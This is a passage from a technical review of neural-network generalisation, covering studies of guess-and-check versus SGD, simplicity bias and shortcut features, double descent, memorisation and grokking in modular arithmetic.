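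However, both methods start from one point in the weight space and lower the loss gradually, as SGD does but without calculating gradients, rather than sampling the space at random. *RSO* (2020) had already trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a similar search, which keeps a random change to a weight if it lowers the loss. Such results suggest that networks can generalise without exact gradients, but they do not show whether the gradual descent matters. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their larger experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

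### SGD from better starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check experiment and found a problem with its version of SGD. They collected 2,000 LeNet networks from each method, all fitted to the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

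Large weights give large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies an example correctly. If the correct class's output is higher than the other's by 20, the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference is only about two billionths of its maximum size. If the difference is 0.2, the gradient is 45% of the maximum. With large starting weights, SGD therefore nearly stops once it has fitted the examples, and leaves the class boundary close to them. With smaller starting weights, it continues to move the boundary away.

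Changing the scale doesn't affect guess and check with these networks, because their classifications stay the same. So the close match between the two methods was a coincidence that depended on the starting scale.

Peleg and Hein then stopped well-initialised SGD after a single pass through the data, when its normalised losses were similar to those from guess and check. Among networks with losses in the same range, those trained with SGD still predicted better on average. They also used networks found by guess and check as starting points for SGD. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case, and they ended up about as good as networks trained from ordinary starting weights.

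On 16 digits, SGD clearly tends to find better solutions than the typical one, cutting the error from 17.2% to 3.7%. But guess and check, which uses no gradients, also found networks with far less than the 50% error of a coin toss. The architecture and the random weights therefore account for a good deal of the generalisation, and SGD adds to it.

Peleg and Hein conclude that the best solutions occupy a small part of the volume that fits the data. This is compatible with what Huang and colleagues had found, because excellent and disastrous solutions can both be rare. Their poisoned networks were deliberately trained to get most new examples wrong, whereas a typical network from guess and check is only mediocre.

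### Wider and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein next varied the size of the network to see whether the benefit of extra weights comes from SGD or from the architecture. They tested LeNet, a multilayer perceptron and a small ResNet (a convolutional network with connections that skip layers). Each task was to tell apart two classes, such as 0 and 7 or birds and ships, with at most 32 training examples for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10.

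Making the networks wider improved SGD's accuracy throughout. Guess and check's accuracy stayed about the same, apart from a slight gain for the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10, and the probability that a random network fitted the training data did not change. The researchers therefore attributed the benefit of width to SGD. Good solutions do exist in narrow networks, since the narrowest one fitted all its training examples and generalised well when trained on 400, but SGD did not find such solutions from a few examples.

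Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check improves with width, but only within bands of normalised loss. They normalised by dividing the output by the size of the weights, which Peleg and Hein argue is misleading when comparing networks of different widths. When Peleg and Hein normalised by how steeply the output changes with the input, accuracy within a band fell as width increased. Average accuracy is a safer measure because it needs no normalisation.

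Adding layers, by contrast, consistently made guess and check do worse, while SGD did worse or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attributed the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with plenty of data, and they suspect this would also hold for guess and check.

Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training examples, which Peleg and Hein took as a sign that they compute more complex functions. But Valle Pérez and colleagues had found that extra layers made random Boolean functions simpler. A low chance of fitting is compatible with either, because a random network that gives the same answer to every input is as simple as possible but never fits a training set with two classes. Peleg and Hein note that random networks can be biased towards constant answers and then do worse than random labels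 on small training sets.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of width and depth mathematically, using matrix factorisation. This simplified model represents a matrix (a table of numbers) as the product of two or more other matrices. A typical task is to fill in missing entries in the table. The number of matrices multiplied together corresponds to a network's depth, and their inner dimension to its width. They proved that, in this model, guess and check generalises worse as the width grows and better as the depth grows.

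Simplicity here means low rank. In a table of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same row. A two-by-two table might have 1 and 2 in its first row, and 3 and a blank in its second. The blank must be 6 if the table has rank 1, but it can be any number if rank 2 is also allowed.

An informal argument makes both results plausible. With a width of 1, the product always has rank 1, so the known entries determine the missing one. With a large width, each entry is a sum of many random products. These sums behave almost like independent random numbers, so the known entries give almost no information about the missing one. A product of many random matrices, by contrast, stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is close to rank 1.

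A wide neural network for images gives related outputs for two similar pictures even when its weights are random, because the pictures share many pixel values. The rows and columns in the table-filling task have no such similarity. The theorem therefore shows that a simplicity bias can disappear as a model gets wider, but it does not imply that this will happen with photographs.

### The volume around a trained network

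Guess and check cannot find a trained language model, but one can still estimate how much of the weight space behaves like it. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) took Pythia 31M, a small language model, and estimated the probability that weights drawn from its starting distribution would nearly reproduce its trained behaviour. They allowed a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of up to 0.01 nats. For example, if the trained model gave two possible next tokens a probability of 50% each, the randomly drawn model could give them about 57% and 43%.

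EleutherAI's *inductive bias*, a follow-up post from the research group that trained Pythia, applies the same approach to random networks and reports its results as "star domain" volumes. A star domain is a region that contains the straight line from its centre to any of its points. As in the work of Huang and colleagues, the volume is determined by the distance from the centre to the boundary in each direction.

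A tiny probability is no evidence against the volume hypothesis, since any particular behaviour of a large model is extremely unlikely under random weights. The probability has to be compared with that of other behaviours that fit the training data equally well. The estimate also covers only the region around one set of weights, but the same function occurs elsewhere, for example after swapping two hidden units along with their connections.

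### From 30 to 600 training images

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, tested the volume hypothesis on larger datasets. They adapted methods for simulating molecules to estimate the volume of weight space that gives each combination of training loss and performance on new data. In physics, entropy is the logarithm of such a volume. In many of their tasks, the most common kind of low-loss network performed at least as well as one trained with carefully tuned SGD, which they called the high-entropy advantage. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

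That seems to contradict Peleg and Hein. But Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the two groups had used very different amounts of data and so tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each weight in their networks was either −1 or +1, which makes the number of possible networks finite, though the smallest architecture allowed 2^75,958.

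They counted these networks with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. The algorithm starts with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q) and takes a random walk through the weight settings. Each step has three parts:

1. Propose flipping a few weights, typically between three and nine, and work out the new A and Q.
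2. Accept the change with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.

Each visit to a pair makes the walk less likely to return there. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and continues, repeating this until f is almost exactly 1. If one pair contains a thousand times as many networks as another, an ordinary random walk would spend a thousand times as long there. The visits even out only when the estimate for the larger pair is a thousand times the estimate for the smaller one, so the final estimates give the relative numbers of networks.

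To save computing time, the researchers considered only networks with at most five training errors and covered a limited range of test accuracy around the most common value. They divided this range among several walks that could swap positions. The longest run still took 645 hours.

Among the networks that fitted every training image, the number of networks fell steeply on both sides of the most common test accuracy, so a randomly sampled one would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. The table compares this most common accuracy with the average accuracy of networks trained on the whole training set at every step.

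| Dataset and network | 30 images: random / gradient | 300 images: random / gradient | 600 images: random / gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
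| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

From 30 to 300 images, the advantage of gradient training shrank in every case, with both full and small batches. From 300 to 600 images, it grew in four of the 12 comparisons across both batch types. At 600 images, gradient training was still ahead by 5 to 14 percentage points.

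Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They suggest this reconciles the earlier studies. It would also fit the near-equality that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 digits.

Some of the shrinkage is unavoidable, however, because if the network can express the true function, both methods should approach 100% accuracy with enough data, which closes the gap. With full-batch training, the ratio of their error rates rose with more data for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the random base networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the gradient-trained ones with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Data size therefore explains part of the disagreement between Peleg and Hein's results and those of Yang and colleagues, but the trend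 up to 600 images is too uneven to show that it explains all of it.

The gradient-trained networks also differed from ordinary ones in having binary weights. Training used Adam to adjust a continuous weight behind each binary one, so the results concern Adam and binary weights rather than plain SGD. Pakman and colleagues present their networks as a way to isolate an effect, not as a model of large-scale training.

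### Conflicts over width and depth

Data size does not obviously account for the results on width and depth, which differ from study to study even for randomly sampled networks.

| Study | Setting | Effect of width on random networks | Effect of depth on random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes of images, up to 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
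| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes of images, 30 to 600 examples, binary weights | Better in five of six comparisons | Better in three of six, worse in three |

Alexander and colleagues proved their result for a different kind of model, so it need not conflict with either set of experiments. The two image studies are harder to reconcile. Peleg and Hein had attributed the benefit of width to SGD, but in the binary networks, extra width raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on average for both random sampling and full-batch gradient training. Accuracy often varied by more than that between training runs. Peleg and Hein also widened every layer, while Pakman and colleagues widened only one. Pakman and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to the particular networks and datasets, which is plausible, but nobody has yet tested this by varying them one at a time.

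Pakman and colleagues also question whether the volume hypothesis can be a fundamental explanation. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the true labels of new examples, so the training data and architecture alone do not determine which regions of weight space generalise well. With random labels, every region that fits the training data predicts at chance level on average, however large it is. They therefore attribute the large volume of good solutions to simplicity bias, in cases where the true function is among the simple ones that the architecture favours.

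## When the preference for simple features does harm (from 2020)

If simplicity bias helps when the true function is simple, it should do harm when a function simpler than the true one fits the training data almost as well but fails on other data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which they controlled how simple each feature was.

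Each example was a list of 50 numbers, or coordinates, and belonged to one of two classes. In a "linear" coordinate, one class always lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold at zero separates them. In a "slab" coordinate, the classes alternate in bands along the line, so five bands need four thresholds. The researchers counted a coordinate as simpler if a classifier needs fewer linear pieces to make the best use of it, which here means fewer thresholds. Their main dataset had one linear coordinate and 49 five-band ones, and any one of the 50 was enough to determine the class.

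To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers replaced a coordinate's value in each test example with the value from another random example. The values are as varied as before but are no longer related to the label. The network's accuracy falls to 50% if it depends on that coordinate alone, and its outputs stay the same if it does not use the coordinate.

Randomising the linear coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomising all 49 slab coordinates at once left their outputs practically unchanged. The results were the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, with 249 slab coordinates instead of 49, with dropout, and with starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. Training with Adam also made no difference, although it did in later experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues. The slabs were not too hard to learn,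 since without the linear coordinate the same networks learned them from the same number of examples and classified new data perfectly.

Shah and colleagues also proved a small version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. In their data, one coordinate, the linear one, is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. Another is 0 for the second class and, at random, +1 or −1 for the first. The rest are noise. Early in training, each example changes a unit's weight on a coordinate in proportion to the coordinate's value, with a sign that depends on the label. These changes all have the same sign on the linear coordinate, but on the other coordinate the changes from the +1s and −1s cancel. An example stops changing the weights once the network classifies it by a wide enough margin. In this case the order of learning determines the final function, because the linear coordinate soon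 provides that margin by itself and the weights on the other coordinate hardly move from their starting values.

The researchers found the same behaviour with pictures. They stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car for one class, and a 1 on a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks classified the pairs perfectly, and swapping the photographs had no effect. Swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

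### A noisy feature and a 5% error

Ignoring the slabs does not reduce accuracy on new data from the same source as long as the linear coordinate is always right. Shah and colleagues therefore made that coordinate unreliable by giving 10% of the examples a value between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of class, so the best threshold on it was right 95% of the time. The other 49 coordinates had seven slabs each and still determined the label exactly.

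When the researchers left out the noisy coordinate, networks trained on 40,000 examples reached about 100% accuracy on new data. With it, accuracy was 94.0% to 94.9%, even though the researchers chose the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each network. Accuracy again fell to 50% when they randomised the noisy coordinate. Adding a less informative feature had made the networks less accurate on data from the same source as the training set.

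The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than any threshold on the noisy coordinate can reach. A threshold gets about 2,000 of the training examples wrong, though the slabs would have predicted all of them correctly. The networks must have fitted most of these examples in some way that did not carry over to new ones.

Averaging the outputs of several networks did not help either. In a version where the linear coordinate was uninformative for half the examples, the networks all relied on it and made the same mistakes, so accuracy stayed at 75%.

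### Unused directions in real pictures

Shah and colleagues built the features into their data, which is not possible with ordinary photographs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias without requiring anyone to name the features. A network has this form of simplicity bias if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space, and a second network trained on the remaining directions also classifies well.

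They proved that, under some further technical conditions, this happens in very wide networks with one hidden layer when the features are independent within each class and only one of them separates the classes linearly by a wide enough margin. The theorem describes where training ends up if it continues indefinitely, so longer training would not bring in the other features. They kept to one hidden layer because nobody had described that end point as precisely for deeper networks.

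The researchers fed the 2,048 output features of ResNet-50, a large image network already trained on ImageNet, to a small network with 100 hidden units, and trained only the small network. They then identified the few directions in the features that the small network depended on, and replaced the rest of each picture's features with values from another picture. Waterbirds is a set of composite pictures that place water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land, usually the background that matches the bird.

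| Task | Directions kept | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with the rest swapped | Second network, trained on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ImageNet classes | 1 | 93.05% | 89.94% | 91.35% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 10 | 79.52% | 75.89% | 71.93% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.88% | 91.47% | 89.92% |
| Digit stacked on photograph | 1 | 99.69% | 94.15% | 98.95% |

So the small network left a lot of useful information unused. But a linear classifier for two classes always depends on exactly one direction, and one for ten classes depends on at most ten, so the numbers are roughly what one would expect if the small network had learned something close to a linear function. They also do not show whether the directions it used were less reliable than those it left out. Morwani and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of the first and second networks made predictions more robust to noise added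 to the features.

### Shortcuts in photographs

Shortcut features, which can fail outside the training data, also occur in real images. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) describe earlier networks that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays by relying on metal markers specific to each hospital.

They measured the effect of one such shortcut in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task was to identify blond people, and gender was a good clue because blond men made up only 1% of the pictures. A network trained in the usual way had an average accuracy of 95.3%, but in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender, its accuracy was 46.9%, slightly worse than chance. On Waterbirds, the average accuracy was 98.1% and the worst-group accuracy was 74.9%.

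These failures barely change the average, since it weights each group by its share of the training data. They are weaker evidence about simplicity than the slab experiments, because nobody measured how simple the two CelebA features were. It isn't obvious that gender is simpler to read from a photograph than hair colour, and the network may have used gender only because it helped predict hair colour.

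### Retraining the last layer

A network that gives the wrong answer for a water bird on land may never have learned to recognise the bird, or it may recognise the bird but give more weight to the background. To tell these apart, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the pictures. They then tested each network on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background.

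| Training pictures with a matching background | Lowest group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Lowest group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched pairs of bird and background could recognise the birds nearly as well as the one trained on balanced data. The background had mostly overridden that ability rather than prevented the network from learning it.

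This suggests retraining only the classifier's last layer, which takes little compute. That layer is a linear model whose inputs are the network's internal features. Suppose one feature is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, another is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and a positive score means "water bird". With weights of 3 and 1, a water bird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the network misclassifies it. Changing the weights to 0.2 and 2 raises the score to 1.8, which corrects the error without changing the features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore discarded the last layer and fitted a new one on a small dataset in which all groups were equally common.

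The lowest accuracy on any group rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, about matching the best methods that retrain the whole network. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on both datasets, because the shortcut had helped on the common groups.

All these networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may be where they learned the features for recognising birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every pair in some of the mismatched groups. Yet a new last layer could still identify the bottom picture accurately if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When 1% or 5% of the training pairs were mismatched, it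 could identify the photographs accurately too.

Retraining also has limits on ordinary photographs. When an object's shape and surface texture conflict, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer raised this to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained from the start on pictures with their natural textures removed.

These results are consistent with the experiments of Shah and colleagues, who tested what a network's output depends on, not what its internal features contain. But they narrow the conclusion, because in many cases the bias towards the simple feature lies mainly in how the last layer weights the features. Retraining that layer to remove the bias takes information that ordinary training does not have. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that it requires a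 small dataset unaffected by the shortcut, and that someone has to know what the shortcut is to assemble one. Without that dataset, the network continues to use the shortcut.

In both sets of experiments, a simple feature was wrong or useless for a small share of the training examples, but the results differed. When 5% of the pairs were mismatched, the networks of Kirichenko and colleagues learned the complex feature well. The networks of Shah and colleagues ignored their complex feature, the slabs, even though the best threshold on the simple feature was also wrong for 5% of examples. So the share of exceptions alone does not determine whether a network learns the complex feature. How hard that feature is to learn presumably also matters.

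### The price of a complex feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine the two factors in one formula based on description length. Like Goldblum and colleagues, they count the bits needed to record the labels with the help of a rule. If describing the rule takes L bits and correcting its predictions takes an average of c bits per example, the total for N examples is

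L + cN.

The cost of the rule is paid once, while the cost of the corrections grows with the data. A learner that minimises the total uses a cheap, inaccurate rule when it has few examples and an expensive, accurate one when it has many. It switches when the saving on the data exceeds the extra cost of the rule, at

N = (L₂ − L₁)/(c₁ − c₂),

where 1 stands for the shortcut and 2 for the complex feature.

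In an invented example, a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and leaves 0.30 bits per example to encode, about right for a rule that is wrong 5% of the time. The complex feature takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.05 bits per example. It needs 990 more bits but saves 0.25 bits on each example, so the switch to the complex feature comes at 990/0.25 = 3,960 examples.

| Examples | Total with the shortcut | Total with the complex feature |
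|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 310 bits | 1,050 bits |
| 3,960 | 1,198 bits | 1,198 bits |
| 10,000 | 3,010 bits | 1,500 bits |

If the shortcut were less accurate and left 0.55 bits per example, the switch would come at 1,980 examples. If the complex feature instead took 2,000 bits to describe, the switch would come at 7,960. When the shortcut has no exceptions in the training data, the complex feature saves no bits, so the switch never comes, however much data there is. This fits the result for the stacked pictures in which the digit always matched the label.

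More data can also make a learner less reliable. Suppose the dependable feature is the simpler one, and a more complicated feature predicts the training labels better but fails elsewhere. With enough examples, the complicated feature's better fit outweighs the learner's preference for simplicity, and the learner comes to rely on it. Simplicity bias may therefore protect the learner at intermediate dataset sizes, where there are enough examples to rule out the crude shortcut but too few to favour the complicated feature.

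### Predicting the switch

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions with coloured handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units to classify whether a digit was at least 5. In one set-up, the digit's shape always predicted the label and its colour did so 75% of the time. In another, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. Colour combined with a code at the edge of the picture gave the exact label, but to use the code the network had to learn 100 arbitrary patterns.

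The number of bits per label needed to correct a rule's predictions is the rule's average error on new examples. The researchers estimated the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself from how quickly networks learned it. They scrambled all the features except one, trained networks on more and more examples, and added up how many more bits per label the earlier networks needed than the final one. For instance, if a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 200 and 0.05 bits from then on, describing the rule takes 0.95 × 100 + 0.45 × 200 = 185 bits.

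They then trained networks on all the features together, at many dataset sizes, and recorded the size at which the networks began to depend more on one feature than on the other. As predicted, the networks in the first set-up switched from colour to shape as the data grew. In the second, their dependence on shape rose and then fell as they learned the code. Networks switched at a smaller dataset size when a shortcut was made less accurate, and at a larger one when patterns were added to the code. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976.

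The theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only rules that use one type of feature, but the networks switched gradually. The test also covers only small networks and simple pictures, since each estimate requires training many networks from scratch. "Simple" here means quick to learn for the same kind of network whose choices the theory predicts. The experiment therefore shows that how fast a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it uses when both are available, but not that networks prefer short descriptions in a code chosen independently of them.

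### Simplicity as an explanation of generalisation

The noisy slab data show why this distinction matters. The noisy coordinate gives no information about the labels of 10% of the examples, and correcting each of those labels takes 1 bit, which comes to 4,000 bits for 40,000 examples. A written rule needs one threshold for the noisy coordinate and six for a slab. At 16 bits per threshold, the slab rule is 80 bits longer, but beyond 800 examples it saves more bits than it adds. The networks had 50 times as many examples and still did not use the slab rule.

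Marty and colleagues' account is consistent with this if these networks learn slabs so slowly that, by their measure, slabs take more than 4,000 bits. That is quite possible, but nobody has measured it. Either way, the networks did not find the function with the shortest description in the ordinary sense, although it fitted every training example and would have predicted new ones perfectly. So it is too strong to say that networks generalise because training finds the shortest rule that fits.

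One can still make the weaker claim that networks generalise when the features they learn most easily also determine the labels. This claim is about the data as well as the networks, as the no-free-lunch theorem would lead one to expect. It also depends on what counts as generalising. By the usual standard of performance on new data from the same source, the CelebA network generalised very well, averaging 95.3% accuracy, partly because it used gender as a shortcut. Simplicity bias could fully explain that success without giving any reason to trust the network on a different set of photographs.

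## Memorising and generalising in the same network (2019 to grokking in 2022 and after)

A network that fits all its training data must also fit the exceptions, which its easily learned features get wrong. On the capacity view, this should damage its predictions more as the network grows. In experiments, the damage often peaks at one size and then shrinks as the network grows further.

### Double descent

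Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal described this pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as in the textbook account. The error peaks around the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit every training example, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They named the whole curve double descent. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) puts the theoretical threshold where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples times the number of classes. That would be 500,000 parameters for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10 classes.

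Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are 100 examples whose labels contain random errors with variance σ², and p independent features that follow a bell curve. When many sets of weights fit the examples, the learner chooses the one with the smallest norm. On average, the label errors then add σ²p/(99 − p) to the squared test error if p is below 99, and 100σ²/(p − 101) if p is above 101.

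| Features | Test error added by noisy labels, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With 100 features, only one set of weights fits the data, and reproducing every label error can require huge weights that cancel out on the training inputs but not on new ones. With 1,000 features, many sets of weights fit the data, and the one with the smallest norm fits the errors with small weights. The second descent therefore depends on an inductive bias towards small norms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same explanation of the curve for neural networks, and warns that it does not mean larger models always generalise better. In the linear example, a very large model has few examples per feature, so its smallest-norm fit misses much of the true pattern.

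The formula also implies that more data can increase error, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) points out. With 100 features, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 98 raises the added error from 1.0 to 98, because the extra examples move the model to its threshold.

In 2019, Nakkiran, Kaplun and others found double descent in deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes, with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. Test error rose to a peak and then fell, both as network size increased and as training continued.

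Label noise affects the peak in these networks, as it does in the formula. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that adding noise made the peak higher and moved it to larger networks, presumably because wrong labels take more capacity to fit. It also found that some combinations of model and task have no peak. Early stopping makes the peak less pronounced, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), because training ends before the network fits the noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions the practical importance of double descent because it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

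Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects to treating the double descent curve as a discovery about deep learning. He traces it back about three decades to work by the physicist Manfred Opper, and the 2018 paper also showed it in random forests, which average many decision trees. Wilson adds that beyond the peak, larger models fit the training data about as well as smaller ones but can be more compressible. On that account, the second descent is a case of simplicity bias, with simplicity measured by description length.

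### Why rare examples may have to be memorised

Double descent suggests that a large network can memorise noise with little loss of accuracy on new data. In 2019, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorisation can be necessary for the best accuracy.

His argument starts from the many rare kinds of example in real data. A class such as "truck" includes common pictures and a long tail of odd ones, many of which appear only once in a training set. A learner that sees a single odd picture cannot tell whether it is mislabelled or shows a genuine but rare kind of truck. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 training pictures are the only ones of their kind, and each kind makes up one in 50,000 of all pictures. These kinds then account for 10% of new pictures. A learner that ignores the 5,000 odd examples and guesses among ten classes gets nine-tenths of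 these new pictures wrong, which adds nine percentage points to its error. A learner that memorises the examples can get most of the new pictures right, provided they resemble the stored picture of the same kind. The benefit disappears if most of the odd examples are errors, or if their kinds are so rare that they almost never appear again.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested this in 2020, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They defined how far a network memorises an example as

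P(correct on the example when trained with it) − P(correct on it when trained without it).

If networks classify a picture correctly 99% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its memorisation score is the difference, 0.79. Retraining without each picture in turn would take far too long, so the researchers trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Every picture was then in the training set for some networks and missing for others. The researchers also used these networks to measure how much each training picture helped with each test picture.

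On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the networks memorised 964 training pictures that each clearly helped with at least one test picture. Removing these pictures, under 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from about 76% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the drop was on the test pictures that the removed pictures had helped with.

This is good evidence that memorising can improve predictions, but the 964 pictures were selected for being useful, so the typical memorised picture helps less. Some of the pairs were also near-duplicates, and part of the benefit may come from how the dataset was collected.

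### Grokking

In these image experiments, a network learns the general pattern and the exceptions in the same training run, and Arpit and colleagues had found that it learns the pattern first. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the opposite order, with the network learning the pattern hundreds of thousands of steps later.

Their data were tables of arithmetic with some entries left blank, like a Sudoku. One table was division modulo 97, in which x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, ignoring multiples of 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 97 + 1. The researchers gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 49 comes after 48. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. They trained a small transformer, with about 400,000 parameters, on half of them and tested it on the rest.

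The transformer fitted the training entries almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other entries hardly improved for 100,000 steps, and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. For much of that time, its loss on those entries rose. Anyone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network had only memorised the training entries. Power and colleagues called the late improvement grokking.

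The delay depends strongly on the share of the table used for training. For a table that combines reorderings of five objects, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the entries, each percentage point less data raised the median time to reach 99% accuracy on unseen entries by 40% to 50%. Training on 25% of the table therefore took five to eight times as long as training on 30%. The time needed to fit the training entries stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, the network learned the training entries and the unseen ones at almost the same time. Grokking therefore happens mainly when there is barely enough data to find the rule. For some tables, the network had not generalised by the end of training. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed to do so even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

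Weight decay had the largest effect of the training changes that Power and colleagues tried, more than halving the data needed to generalise compared with most of the others. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less, so the researchers thought that a preference for small weights explained only part of the benefit. Their million-step run on division used no weight decay.

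Grokking is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks learn simple functions first, if a simple function is one with a short description. The rule for a table of modular arithmetic fits on one line, while a list of its thousands of answers is long, yet the network memorises the answers before it learns the rule. The rule is not simple when measured by sensitivity, however, because changing either number in a modular sum always changes the answer, much as flipping any bit changes a parity.

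### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network that has grokked performs modular addition. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a frequency k, it represents a number a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/113, which is a point on a circle. Using standard trigonometric identities, it combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b. It then gives each possible answer c a score,

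cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. A single frequency is not very decisive. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network therefore added up the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

The researchers checked this by editing the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

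Knowing the final mechanism, they could go back and look for it earlier in training. One measure was the network's loss when only the five frequencies were left in its outputs, which shows how good the rule is by itself. The other was the loss on the training data with the five frequencies removed, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. Together they divided the run into three phases:

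- In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training data and made no use of the five frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, the rule took shape and the network came to depend on it for the training data, although accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded, the weights shrank sharply and test accuracy jumped.

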